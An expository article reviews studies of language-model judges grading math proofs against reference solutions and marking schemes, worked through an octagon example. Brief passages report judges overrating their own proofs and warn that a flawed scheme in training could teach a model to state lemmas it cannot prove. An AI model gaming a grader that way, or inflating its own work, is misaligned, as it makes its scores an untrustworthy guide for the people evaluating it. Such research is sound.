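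Excluding the answers, the average process score is about 4.2. The penalties lowered it by around 3 points, so without them it would have been about 7, well above the average answer score. The gap between the answer and reasoning scores therefore depends heavily on the penalties, one of which is based on length.

Of the 996 solutions with right answers, 66 (6.6%) had a process score of 3 or less. Zheng and colleagues call these lucky guesses. Some probably are, but a sound solution like B could also score 3 or less with this formula.

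Their comparison with human graders supports this concern. The skeleton-based scores had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.436 with the human scores, compared with 0.608 when the same model judged the steps given only the problem and the final answer. This is surprising because the human graders also awarded up to 7 of the 10 points for covering the skeleton. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the judge without the skeleton was better at recognizing valid solutions that depart from it. The two judges also had different prompts, so the skeleton may not account for the whole difference.

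### When a valid solution takes another route

The trouble with B comes from treating "there are 28 pairs of vertices" as necessary. A's argument depends on it, but the problem can be solved without it. A grader therefore has to distinguish between solutions that only differ from the reference and solutions that contradict a true statement in it.

B differs from A but contradicts nothing in it. B's 40 is consistent with A's 20 because B correctly describes it as counting each diagonal twice. D's 40 contradicts A because D presents it as the number of diagonals. If A is right, D must be wrong, and so must any solution that claims an octagon has 24 pairs of vertices.

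A contradiction with the gold solution is strong evidence that a step is wrong, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the step is valid. For example, C makes an unsupported claim but doesn't contradict A, because the claim happens to be true. When a step has no counterpart in the gold solution, the judge must check it directly, as it would without a reference.

Grading prompts differ on which alternative steps they accept. Mahdavi and colleagues allow alternative steps that don't contradict key facts in the reference, but require them to be fully justified. An incomplete alternative earns no credit, even if its main idea is right. *ExpRL* (2026) is stricter and counts a step from another approach only if it explicitly supports "the same necessary intermediate claims" as the reference. Under this rule, whether B passes depends on which claims the judge considers necessary, and B fails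 if they include the 28 pairs.

A judge may mark down other methods even when its prompt allows them. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, studied 30 student submissions to a five-part proof problem in a university course on economics and computing. Their grader, built from OpenAI's o3-mini, was given the instructor's solution and told twice that a student's solution did not have to match it. It still sometimes gave lower marks to approaches that differed significantly from the instructor's.

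Mahinpei and colleagues don't report how often this happened. The grader gave the same mark for solution quality as a graduate teaching assistant 67% of the time, while graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed with each other 87% of the time. Differences in method explain only some of the grader's disagreement, because it also treated errors more harshly and objected to skipped steps that the course allowed. The study shows that the problem occurs in real coursework, but one course and one fairly old model can't show how common it is.

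A larger study, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), found a hint of the same rigidity in physics. Five models marked 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions. Without a reference, all five gave no marks to 9 answers that humans had given full marks. With the official solution, that number rose to 12. The researchers suggest that the solution gave the models a stricter template, which led them to reject rounded values or different wording, but an increase of three could be chance. The solution clearly helped with the opposite error. The number of answers that received full marks from all five models but none from humans fell from 13 to 2.

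Judges can also mistake incomplete work for an alternative method. In one case from *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a student wrote a fragment of a derivation for the first part of a problem and left the second part blank. The judge described the fragment as an efficient alternative to the reference method and gave roughly full credit for the first part. The expert gave the whole answer 1 mark out of 14. A prompt that encourages judges to accept alternative methods must therefore also require those methods to be complete.

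One remedy is to collect several references and use the closest, and another is to adapt the reference to the solution. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to find the first error in a solution even when they had the reference. The researchers therefore had a model write a corrected version of the student's solution that kept the student's method and changed only what was necessary. For D, the result would look like B, and D would match it up to the missing division, whereas D matches almost none of A. The corrected version did align better with students' steps, but a model that doesn't understand an unusual method may replace it with the standard one or "correct" a step that was right.

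### When the reference is wrong

So far, we have assumed that the reference is correct. If it contains an error, we can't tell from a contradiction whether the solution or the reference is wrong. Rizvi and colleagues expect an incorrect reference step to affect only the solution steps aligned with it, but they tested SPARE only with correct references.

To test false references, Yeadon and colleagues had a model corrupt each official solution in one of five ways, such as multiplying a value by ten, flipping a sign or doubling the main number. The five judges then marked the same 1,151 answers against the corrupted solutions. The researchers prompted them to compare each answer with the solution and be strict, but to credit an alternative method if it was clearly correct.

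The average of the five judges' marks differed from the human mark by 12.7% of the available marks with no reference, and by 31.6% with a false one. On five questions worth more than one mark, all five judges gave zero to an answer that humans had marked as fully correct. These answers included multi-step calculations and derivations, so the judges had working they could have checked.

The false solutions harmed the ranking of the answers less. The rank correlation with human marks fell from 0.849 to 0.772, so better answers still tended to score higher, though many scored too low.

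Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found what looks like the opposite problem. They replaced the reference answers to factual questions with false ones and asked thirteen judges whether candidate answers were correct according to the reference. Many judges rejected answers that matched it. The effect was largest on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the false reference was a random answer of the same type:

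| Judge, given a false reference | Accepted the true answer | Accepted the answer that matched the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.2% | 98.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 76.0% | 92.7% |

GPT-5 followed the reference. GPT-4o rejected most answers of both kinds, as if an answer had to match both the reference and the model's own answer. The small Qwen model usually accepted an answer that matched either one.

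These results are compatible with the physics study. The physics answers existed before the researchers corrupted the reference solutions, so few of them would have contained the same errors. That study mainly shows how judges treat a right answer when the reference is wrong, which corresponds to the first column of results. GPT-5 and GPT-4o usually rejected such answers too. The second column covers answers that agree with the false reference, which the physics study barely included. A judge that accepts an answer only if it agrees with both the reference and the judge's own beliefs would produce the failures in both studies.

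The studies also define success differently. When a correct answer conflicts with a false reference, Yeadon and colleagues wanted judges to recognize that the physics is correct, whereas Lee and colleagues wanted them to follow the reference and reject the answer.

This may help explain why written reasoning had different effects. In the physics study, asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason step by step before marking reduced its error with false solutions from 36.9% to 25.3% of the available marks. In the study by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ dropped by 48.7 percentage points when random false references replaced the true ones, and by 66.2 points when it also reasoned step by step. In both cases, reasoning seems to have made the judge rely more on its own knowledge. But with more plausible false references, reasoning made GPT-4o follow them slightly better, and a separate DeepSeek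 model that always reasons before answering did no better than the original with false physics solutions.

The strength of the judge's belief also matters. GPT-4o accepted 60.5% of SciQ answers that matched a plausible false reference, compared with 14.0% when the false reference was random. Judges were nearly as accurate when the false reference was their own mistaken answer as when the reference was true. Explicitly instructing GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its drop with random references from 48.7 points to 34.1.

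Neither study shows how a flawed mathematical argument in the reference affects a judge. Lee and colleagues used short factual answers, and most of the physics questions were worth only one or two marks. Both studies put the falsehood in the answer, where a judge can notice it without following any reasoning. A mathematical reference can reach the right answer through a false lemma or with a case missing. A judge that trusted such a reference might reject a sound proof that contradicts the lemma and pass a flawed proof that repeats it.

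Testing this would require two references for each problem, one correct and one corrupted, and two solutions, one sound and one that repeats the corrupted reference's errors. For the octagon, the corrupted reference could list 26 pairs of vertices and 6 sides, which still leaves 20 diagonals. Whichever reference it receives, a judge that follows the argument should accept B and reject a solution that copies those numbers.

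## Turning a reference solution into a marking scheme

A reference solution shows only one way to solve a problem. If a marking scheme describes in general enough terms what a solution has to achieve, two solutions with hardly a line in common can both earn full marks.

### A scheme for the octagon

Solution A counts 28 pairs of vertices and removes the 8 sides. In more general terms, it makes a count that includes every diagonal and then removes whatever doesn't belong. That description gives a seven-point scheme:

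| Earned for | Points | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A justified count that includes every diagonal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Removing what the count includes wrongly or twice | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct arithmetic in these two steps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 4 |

B scores poorly when compared line by line with A, but it gets full marks under the scheme because its count of 40 includes every diagonal and halving removes the duplicates. D makes the same count and earns the points for it. The scheme therefore ranks D above C, the reverse of their order under outcome evaluation.

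The wording of the last item matters because a point for any correct arithmetic would also go to C, whose calculation is correct but irrelevant.

The scheme still partly assumes the method of Solution A. Suppose Solution E numbers the vertices and counts only the new diagonals at each one: 5 from the first, 5 from the second, then 4, 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 20. E is correct, but it has no overcount to remove, so a literal grader would give it 4 points, the same as D. Whoever writes the scheme could fix this by rewording the second item to reward any count that includes each diagonal exactly once, but they would first have to think of solutions like E.

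Another remedy is to write more than one scheme. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) describes a grading system that can attach several schemes to a problem to cover different valid strategies. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how well judges grade university-level proofs, relied on its human graders' judgment instead. The graders had a scheme adapted to each problem and instructions to give full credit to any logically complete proof, whatever its method.

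### Having a model write the scheme

Ma and colleagues needed marking schemes for ProofBench, their dataset of graded proofs. It contains 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam. Three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) each wrote one proof per problem, for a total of 435. Most competitions don't publish their marking schemes, so the researchers had a model write schemes from the problems and reference solutions.

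The format follows advice that Evan Chen wrote for graders of the USEMO, an American olympiad. A scheme lists checkpoints that earn points, observations that earn none, and deductions for particular mistakes. The prompt reserves at least 4 of the 7 points for the critical steps. A grader may apply only the largest deduction. A slip in notation or arithmetic loses no points unless it breaks the argument.

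The model writes a separate chain of checkpoints for each approach it can identify. The grader scores every chain and keeps only the highest total. If points were added across chains, a student who counted 28 pairs, gave up, and started again with 8 × 5 could get the points for a full count twice.

One of the published schemes is for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. It awards:

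- 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case
- 2 points for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position
- 2 points for deducing that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row
- 2 points for proving that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots

The last checkpoint accepts either of two standard proofs. The others mostly follow the reference solution, so credit for a different approach would depend on how flexible the grader is.

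Two experts rated trial marking schemes from 0 to 3, where 3 meant as good as an expert's own. They preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro's schemes to o3's. In the second round of trials, both experts rated 35 of 36 schemes 2 or higher. In the final dataset, the experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable and of high quality.

They complained mainly that many schemes gave points for just stating a lemma or formula, without a proof or any sign of why it mattered. They also found that partial credit tended to follow the official solution. For one USEMO problem, Chen's own scheme gave points for any justified bound according to its strength, so a weaker result reached by another method could earn credit, while the model's scheme divided the points among the steps of the official solution.

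The experts therefore graded the proofs using the schemes as a guide to the expected solution rather than a checklist, and could give full marks to a valid proof that missed most of the checkpoints.

*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) later used schemes in this format to train a 4-billion-parameter model. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the schemes for about 5,000 olympiad problems, and a small judge, gpt-oss-20B, used them to score the model's attempts during training. A model this small fails nearly every attempt at a hard problem, so it would learn little from pass-or-fail grading, while partial credit distinguishes better failures from worse ones. But a badly written scheme also does more harm when it is used for training. If a scheme gives points for stating a lemma, a model can learn to state lemmas it can't prove.

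### Strict and flexible instructions

Ma and colleagues compared a strict and a flexible prompt, giving the judge a reference solution and a marking scheme with both. The strict prompt told the judge that it must follow the scheme. The flexible prompt treated the scheme as advice and put mathematical validity first. If a proof used another method, the judge had to match the proof's steps to checkpoints with the same logical role, and could not deduct points for skipping a step that the method didn't need.

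| Judge | Mean absolute error, flexible | Mean absolute error, strict | Bias, flexible | Bias, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.964 | 1.095 | −0.008 | −0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.342 | 1.231 | +0.626 | +0.316 |
| o4-mini | 1.367 | 1.266 | +0.762 | +0.396 |

The flexible prompt worked better for o3, the strongest of the three models, and the strict prompt worked better for the other two. Ma and colleagues conclude that a strong model can apply a scheme flexibly, while weaker ones need stricter rules to keep them from giving too much credit.

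A simpler explanation is that the strict prompt lowered all three judges' grades by about 0.3 points on average, which helped the two that graded too generously and hurt o3, which didn't. All three ranked the proofs of a given problem slightly less accurately under the strict prompt, with rank correlations 0.03 to 0.05 lower. An evaluator who mainly needs a ranking therefore has little reason to prefer strict instructions, even with a weaker judge.

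The differences in error are only about 0.1 points, and chance could explain them. Ma and colleagues also report results for all the proofs together. A separate result for proofs that use unusual methods would be more informative, because the two prompts should differ most on those.

ProofGrader, the grader that Ma and colleagues tested against tournaments, runs o3 with the flexible prompt. Its mean absolute error was 0.926 using the median of five runs and averaged 0.981 for single runs. It scored 10.8% of the proofs more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low.

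To find out why, the researchers read 50 proofs on which at least two of the five runs differed from the human grade by at least two points. Some proofs scored too high because their layout matched the scheme, with the expected sections and lemmas, even though the central claim was false. Others scored too low because the grader counted one error twice, first by withholding a checkpoint and then by applying a deduction. In the octagon scheme, D already loses 3 points for the missing division, so a further deduction for the wrong answer would punish the same mistake twice. The grader also penalized proofs that began with a failed attempt and then started over successfully, whereas the human graders marked only the final argument.

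### Agreeing with the scheme or with the mathematics

In the main ProofBench experiments, the judge used the same schemes as the human graders. Its agreement with them could therefore come partly from dividing the points in the same way. Ma and colleagues tested this by giving o3 different schemes, along with the usual reference solutions:

| Scheme given to o3 | Mean absolute error | Within one point |
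|---|---|---|
| The human graders' scheme | 0.964 | 76.5% |
| A new scheme by Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same prompt | 1.156 | 70.0% |
| A scheme by o3, from the same prompt | 1.196 | 70.4% |

Accuracy fell with both new sets. The new Gemini schemes came from the same model and prompt as the originals, so they should be about as good on average. (The paper doesn't make clear whether experts corrected any of the originals, which would give those an advantage.) Much of the loss probably comes from differences in how many points the schemes give each part of a proof.

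In the octagon example, another sensible author might consider the initial count easy and give it 1 point, with 5 for correcting it and 1 for arithmetic. A, B and C would still get 7, 7 and 0, but D would drop from 4 to 2. A judge using this scheme would differ by 2 points from a human using the first one, even if both understood D perfectly. The order of the solutions would stay the same. Similarly, in the experiment, o3 ranked the proofs of each problem about as well with the new Gemini schemes as with the originals.

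The schemes help the judge with more than dividing the points. With a reference solution and no scheme, o3's error was 1.330. The graders' own schemes reduced this by 0.366 points, and the new ones by 0.174 and 0.134. Between a third and a half of the benefit therefore remained when the judge and the graders used different schemes, and the rest depended on their using the same one.

Whether that is a flaw depends on the purpose. An examiner who wants a model to reproduce official marks should give it the official scheme and measure agreement with it. But the main results overstate how well the judge can tell whether a proof is sound. The ProofBench graders could also consult an AI-generated assessment before deciding on a grade, which may have brought their grades closer to the judges'.

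A cleaner test would have two groups of experts grade the same proofs with separately written schemes. The disagreement between the groups would show how much the choice of scheme matters. If a judge using the first group's scheme matched the second group's grades as closely as the first group did, it would be about as good as a human.

### Choosing among several references

A single scheme has to anticipate every valid approach. *RefGrader*, by Mahdavi and colleagues, reduces this burden by collecting many reference solutions to each problem, taken from an online mathematics forum, and building the scheme from whichever is closest to the solution being graded. Gemini 2.5 Pro carries out five steps:

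1. It clusters the reference solutions into groups that resemble each other.
2. It matches the solution being graded to the most similar group.
3. It breaks the reference from that group into main steps, each based on a key idea, and smaller substeps.
4. It divides 7 points among the main steps and sets rules for the substeps.
5. It looks for errors in the solution, both directly and by looking for contradictions with the reference, and grades the solution using the scheme.

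If the octagon references included A, B and E, they would probably form three groups, and D would match B's. The scheme for that group could name steps specific to B's method, such as halving the 40, without unfairly marking down solutions like A or E, which would have their own schemes. A solution that resembles none of the references still goes to the nearest group, so the grader judges it by a scheme designed for another method.

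Only steps 2 and 5 depend on the solution being graded. An evaluator can run the other three in advance and reuse the results for every solution to the problem. Each step is a single call to the model, so grading 100 solutions from scratch would take 500 calls. With three groups of references, preparing the schemes takes 7 calls (one to cluster, three to find the main ideas and three to divide the points), and grading the 100 solutions takes 200 more.

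Mahdavi and colleagues tried several ways of dividing the points. In the plain version, the model decides the division. In the "approachability" version, the model first rates how hard each main step is to think of, from 1 to 5, and awards points in proportion. The "milestones" version gives points for how far a solution gets, counting any intermediate result equivalent to one in the reference. A hybrid combines the last two.

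| How the points are divided | Error, 2025 contests | Kappa, 2025 contests | Error, IMO Shortlist | Kappa, IMO Shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.49 | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| Approachability | 1.33 | 0.72 | 1.19 | 0.72 |
| Milestones | 1.26 | 0.73 | 1.20 | 0.71 |
| Hybrid | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.36 | 0.64 |

The contest solutions come from twelve models' attempts at the 2025 IMO and USAMO, and the Shortlist solutions are Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempts at 90 problems proposed for earlier IMOs. The approachability and milestone versions both did better than the plain one, and neither was clearly better. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the hybrid did worse because its two parts conflict. A step's difficulty is specific to one route, while different routes can reach the same milestone.

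These results are less open to the objection about shared schemes. The people who graded the Shortlist solutions used a general four-level scale, from "incorrect" to "correct", with no points for particular steps, so RefGrader's schemes could not have matched theirs. The best version still reached a kappa of 0.72.

Averaging several runs of the same version gave no consistent improvement, except with approachability. Averaging different versions worked better. On the Shortlist, averaging the three better five-step versions with a simpler one without a scheme gave an error of 1.11, lower than any single version's.

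### ProofAutoGrader and averaged scores

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes ProofAutoGrader, which Google DeepMind built to grade solutions to IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, half basic and half advanced. IMO-ProofBench is unrelated to Ma and colleagues' ProofBench. ProofAutoGrader gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, the solution to be graded, a reference solution and grading guidelines for that problem. These guidelines override the general grading rules where the two conflict.

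The grader can award only 7, 6, 1 or 0 points. A 6 is for a nearly correct solution with minor errors, and a 1 is for substantial progress of a kind that the guidelines list. The grader would have to give D either more or less than the 4 it deserves under the octagon scheme. But few olympiad solutions fall in the middle of the scale, so the restriction causes little error on average. On a related set of 1,000 graded proofs, a perfect grader limited to these four grades would differ from the human grade by an average of 3.9% of the available marks, or about 0.27 points.

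Luong and colleagues compared ProofAutoGrader's average grade for each of 14 public models with the average from human experts. The correlation was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Across 170 of the company's internal systems, it was 0.87 on the advanced problems.

These figures are weak evidence of how accurately ProofAutoGrader grades a single solution, because each average covers 30 problems and independent errors largely cancel. If the grader's error on one solution had a standard deviation of 2 points, the error in an average of 30 would have a standard deviation of 2 ÷ √30, or about 0.37 points. A wide range of ability among the models also makes a high correlation more likely. On the advanced problems, the company's best model scored 65.7% and most of the others scored less than 25%, so a grader could tell those models apart while making many mistakes on individual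 proofs. ProofAutoGrader is therefore better suited to comparing models than to grading one solution, and Luong and colleagues advise using it alongside human graders when individual grades matter.

In one of ProofAutoGrader's two published failures, a proof argued that if one quantity is at least as large as each of two others, the first of those two must be at least as large as the second. This is false, since 5 is at least as large as both 1 and 3, but 1 is smaller than 3. The human grader gave the proof 0, but ProofAutoGrader accepted the step.

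In the second, a geometry proof used a method that neither the reference nor the guidelines covered. Its key lemma was false as stated because it omitted a necessary condition, but adding the condition made the lemma easy to prove, and the rest of the argument was complete. The human gave the proof 6 points and ProofAutoGrader gave it 0. ProofAutoGrader correctly judged the lemma false but missed how easily it could be repaired, and the guidelines didn't help with this method.

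### Arguing for every possible grade

Even with a good scheme, a judge may settle on a grade too early and then look for reasons to support it. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* proposes MABGrader, which makes the model write a justification for each grade from 0 to 7. The same model then acts as a judge and rates the fairness of a justification from 1 to 5, and the program converts the rating to a reward between 0 and 1.

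Ratings vary from one attempt to the next, so a single rating of each justification isn't enough, and repeating all eight equally often would waste effort on implausible grades. MABGrader treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must divide a limited number of plays among several slot machines. It tries each grade once. In every later round t, it picks the grade g with the highest value of

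μ_g + c √(2 ln t ÷ N_g).

Here μ_g is the average reward for grade g so far, N_g is the number of times the judge has rated it, and c controls how strongly the method favours grades with few ratings. The researchers used 16 rounds and set c to 0.25.

Suppose that after nine rounds on Solution D, the case for 4 points has two ratings with an average reward of 0.75, and the case for 5 points has one rating with a reward of 0.75. For round 10, the formula gives 0.75 + 0.38 = 1.13 for 4 points and 0.75 + 0.54 = 1.29 for 5 points, so the judge rates the case for 5 points again. If the case for 0 points had one rating with a reward of 0.25, its value would be 0.25 + 0.54 = 0.79, and the method would not choose it.

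The researchers tested MABGrader on 48 solutions to USAMO problems, most of them containing planted errors. They compared it with a majority vote over 16 ordinary grades, using ProofGrader's prompt. Every judge had the reference solution and the marking scheme.

| Model | Kappa, majority vote | Kappa, MABGrader | Bias, majority vote | Bias, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.71 | −0.60 |
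| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 | +1.33 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 | +1.89 | −0.98 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 | +2.21 | +0.20 |

ProofAutoGrader's prompt gave a lower kappa than ProofGrader's with all four models, perhaps because it allows only four grades. MABGrader improved agreement for three of the models, whose grades had been far too high and fell sharply. DeepSeek's grades were already too low, and its kappa did not change. This suggests that MABGrader works largely by getting lenient models to give low grades more readily, though it overcorrected Qwen, whose grades became almost a point too low.

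The size of the gains is uncertain because the test covered only 48 solutions to six problems. The test also does not show that MABGrader would beat the original ProofGrader, which runs on o3, because the majority vote used ProofGrader's prompt with other models. MABGrader also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, because the model refers to both when it defends a grade and when it rates the defence.

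## What a reference adds to the same judge

To measure what a reference contributes, an experimenter has to run the same judge on the same solutions with and without it. A reference might expose errors that a judge without one misses. It might show how much an incomplete solution has achieved, which a judge needs to award partial credit. It might also help weak judges more than strong ones. The evidence is good for partial credit, limited for finding errors, and mixed on whether weak judges benefit more.

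### Catching wrong answers

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports an early test. With the standard prompt, GPT-4 got 14 of 20 judgments on mathematics questions wrong (70%). When it first answered each question on its own and was shown that answer while grading, it got 3 of 20 wrong (15%).

GPT-4's own answer was not a reference in the usual sense, since nobody had checked it and it contained nothing that GPT-4 couldn't work out. The improvement probably came from making the judge solve the problem before grading, which helps only if the judge can solve it. *LiveBench* (2024) used a similar grading prompt on harder material, including competition problems and logic puzzles, and gave the judges no answer to consult. The judges' error rates were so high that the researchers considered language models unsuitable for judging such questions, though they said a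 more detailed prompt might change the result.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' verdicts with human labels for 1,200 model responses, some of them to a new set of finance questions. The judges did poorly on questions they could not answer themselves, and good human-written references greatly improved their agreement with the human labels.

These studies mainly show that a judge given the right answer is better at recognizing a wrong one. The judge can do this without following the argument. In Yeadon and colleagues' physics test, knowing the right answer did not help judges catch flawed reasoning that led to it.

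A strong judge may not need a reference to decide whether a proof is complete. Mahdavi and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished complete proofs from incomplete ones well, with or without a reference. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, GPT-5, without a reference, agreed with human verdicts almost as often as the human graders agreed with each other. But neither study had judges locate the first error in a proof both with and without a reference, so neither shows how much a reference helps them find errors inside an argument.

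### Gauging progress

Partial credit is harder for a blind judge. Ma and colleagues had six models grade the 435 proofs in ProofBench under four conditions. The results for o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were as follows, with the mean absolute error and the bias in points out of 7:

| What the judge also received | o3, error | o3, bias | R1, error | R1, bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.68 | +0.92 | 2.84 | +2.58 |
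| A reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 | 2.74 | +2.45 |
| A marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 | 1.30 | +0.42 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 | 1.36 | +0.73 |

A reference solution reduced o3's error by about a fifth, and a marking scheme reduced it by more than a third. R1's error hardly changed with the reference alone, but the marking scheme cut it by more than half.

The reference did help R1 tell which proofs were stronger. The rank correlation between its grades and the human grades for the same problem rose from 0.10 to 0.29, but R1 still gave proofs almost two and a half points too many on average.

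Judges without a reference struggle because the value of an incomplete proof depends on what is missing. Suppose someone notes that the octagon's 8 vertices form 28 pairs, and stops. A grader with Solution A can see that only a subtraction remains, but without it the grader can't tell whether the count is most of the work or an obvious first step.

Judges rarely have to decide what partial work is worth in problems about octagons, but they do in olympiad problems. In the USAMO problem about a polynomial with a nonreal root, a proof might show only that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position. The marking scheme gives such a proof at most 3 points out of 7, and gives nothing for just stating theorems or working through specific examples. Without the scheme or a solution, a judge has to guess how many points each of these should get.

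Blind judges tended to grade weak proofs too generously. Ma and colleagues compared o3's blind grades with its grades when it had both a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the blind grade was higher in more than 60% of cases. On proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points, blind o3 gave an average of 1.7 points too many. On proofs that deserved 5 to 7 points, o3 gave 0.8 points more with the materials than without them.

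Grading without a reference therefore narrows the range of grades. If the grades given with a reference are about right, a proof worth 1 point gets about 2.7 without one and a proof worth 6 gets about 5.2, so a real difference of 5 points shrinks to about 2.5.

Any poorly informed grader would behave this way, since a grade nearer the middle of the scale is the safest guess. This may also explain much of the apparent leniency. Most of the proofs in ProofBench were weak, and the average human grade in each competition was between 1.26 and 3.09, so a judge whose grades moved towards the middle would give too many points overall.

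Part of the improvement comes from the judge and the human graders using the same marking scheme, but o3 kept about 70% of its improvement over blind grading when it used a newly written scheme.

### Whether the reference is still needed

All six judges did better with a marking scheme than without any materials. Their error fell by between 0.61 points (o3) and 1.54 points (R1). Adding the reference solution to the scheme reduced the error further only for o3. For the other five, the error rose by between 0.04 and 0.37 points, although most of these changes are small enough to be due to chance.

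The effect on bias was more consistent. Adding the reference solution to the scheme made all six judges more generous, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. With the scheme alone, o3 was 0.38 points too harsh on average, and adding the reference solution almost eliminated that bias. Four others were already too generous and became more so, while GPT-5 went from slightly harsh to slightly generous.

The reference alone had the opposite effect, making every judge less generous than when it graded blind. Perhaps a judge with only a reference solution sees how much a weak proof lacks, while a judge working through a marking scheme uses the reference to recognize steps it would otherwise have missed. Ma and colleagues did not test this. An evaluator who already has a good marking scheme should check whether the reference solution still helps the chosen judge.

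The materials also don't stop judges from favouring their own work. Krumdick and colleagues reported that human-written references reduced this tendency, but some of it remained in ProofBench. With both a reference and a scheme, Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own proofs by 1.42 points on average. It overrated R1's by 0.45 and slightly underrated o3's. R1 overrated its own proofs by 0.99 points and Gemini's by almost as much, while o3 underrated its own.

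### Ranking proofs and awarding points

In RefGrader, Mahdavi and colleagues separated the effect of a reference solution from that of a marking scheme. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade each solution in three ways: without either, with only a matched reference, and with the plain version of the full method, which adds a marking scheme.

| What the judge also received | Kappa, 2025 contests | Error, 2025 contests | Rank correlation, 2025 contests | Kappa, IMO Shortlist | Error, IMO Shortlist | Rank correlation, IMO Shortlist |
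|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.36 | 2.32 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 1.76 | 0.60 |
| A matched reference | 0.42 | 2.27 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 1.58 | 0.71 |
| A matched reference and a scheme | 0.67 | 1.49 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 1.26 | 0.74 |

The reference mainly improved the judge's ranking of the solutions, while the scheme did more to bring its grades close to the human ones. On the contest solutions, the reference accounted for 0.09 of the 0.12 increase in rank correlation, but only 0.05 of the 0.83-point drop in error. The share of grades within one point of the human grade was 32% in blind grading, 29% with the reference alone, and 63% after the scheme was added.

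The ProofBench results mostly show the same division. For five of the six judges, a reference solution alone provided a larger share of the scheme's improvement in ranking than of its improvement in error. This makes sense, because a solution shows which of two attempts got further but not how many points each stage is worth. A reference solution may be enough for an evaluator who only needs to pick the best of several proofs, but reproducing an examiner's marks requires a scheme.

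Mahdavi and colleagues also found that the blind judge almost never gave fewer than 3 points, even to solutions that had made no progress, so no cutoff on its grades could reliably separate these solutions from those with some progress. With a matched reference, the judge graded the solutions without progress lower. When it also had a scheme, a cutoff separated the two groups accurately.

The contest results probably understate how badly blind grading does on such solutions. Most of the original solutions had received 0 points, but the researchers kept only about one in seven of these to balance the data. A blind judge that gives nearly every solution 3 points or more would have done even worse on the full collection.

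The full method also makes more calls to the model, but the extra sampling doesn't explain the difference. Averaging repeated blind grades on the Shortlist problems brought no consistent improvement.

Another possibility is that dividing the work into steps helps, whatever the judge sees. Mahdavi and colleagues did not run the divided workflow without a reference, but Ma and colleagues compared their grader with a two-stage version that had the same materials and looked for errors before awarding points. With two stages, the grading error fell by 0.12 points for o4-mini and 0.06 for R1, and rose by 0.10 for o3. These changes are much smaller than the improvement from RefGrader's scheme, so most of that improvement probably came from the scheme's contents.

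### When more information makes a judge worse

The results are less tidy for newer models. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* had judges grade its 48 USAMO solutions, most with planted errors, both blind and with a reference solution and a marking scheme. These results use the most common of 16 grades for each solution:

| Judge | Kappa, blind | Kappa, informed | Bias, blind | Bias, informed |
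|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.49 | 0.65 | −1.08 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.38 | 0.64 | −0.06 | +0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 0.42 | 0.63 | −1.35 | −0.54 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.62 | −0.56 | +0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.13 | +1.23 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.51 | 0.48 | −0.25 | +1.35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.33 | 0.45 | +1.58 | +1.38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.46 | 0.30 | −0.31 | +1.81 |
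| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.42 | 0.28 | −1.00 | +2.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.25 | 0.06 | +1.27 | +3.04 |

Across all ways of combining the grades, the highest blind kappa was 0.53, which GPT-5 mini reached when the researchers averaged its 16 grades. Two human experts had a kappa of 0.76 with each other. The reference and scheme raised kappa by only 0.06 on average. Many of the stronger judges gained 0.12 to 0.27, but others lost up to 0.19.

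The judges that lost accuracy became far too generous. The researchers found that such models often failed to follow the reference solution and invented content. They also suggest that the scheme encouraged these models to award most of the points on each line when the solution merely looked right. The solutions in this test were made by adding errors to correct proofs, so much of their text would have resembled the reference even where the argument failed.

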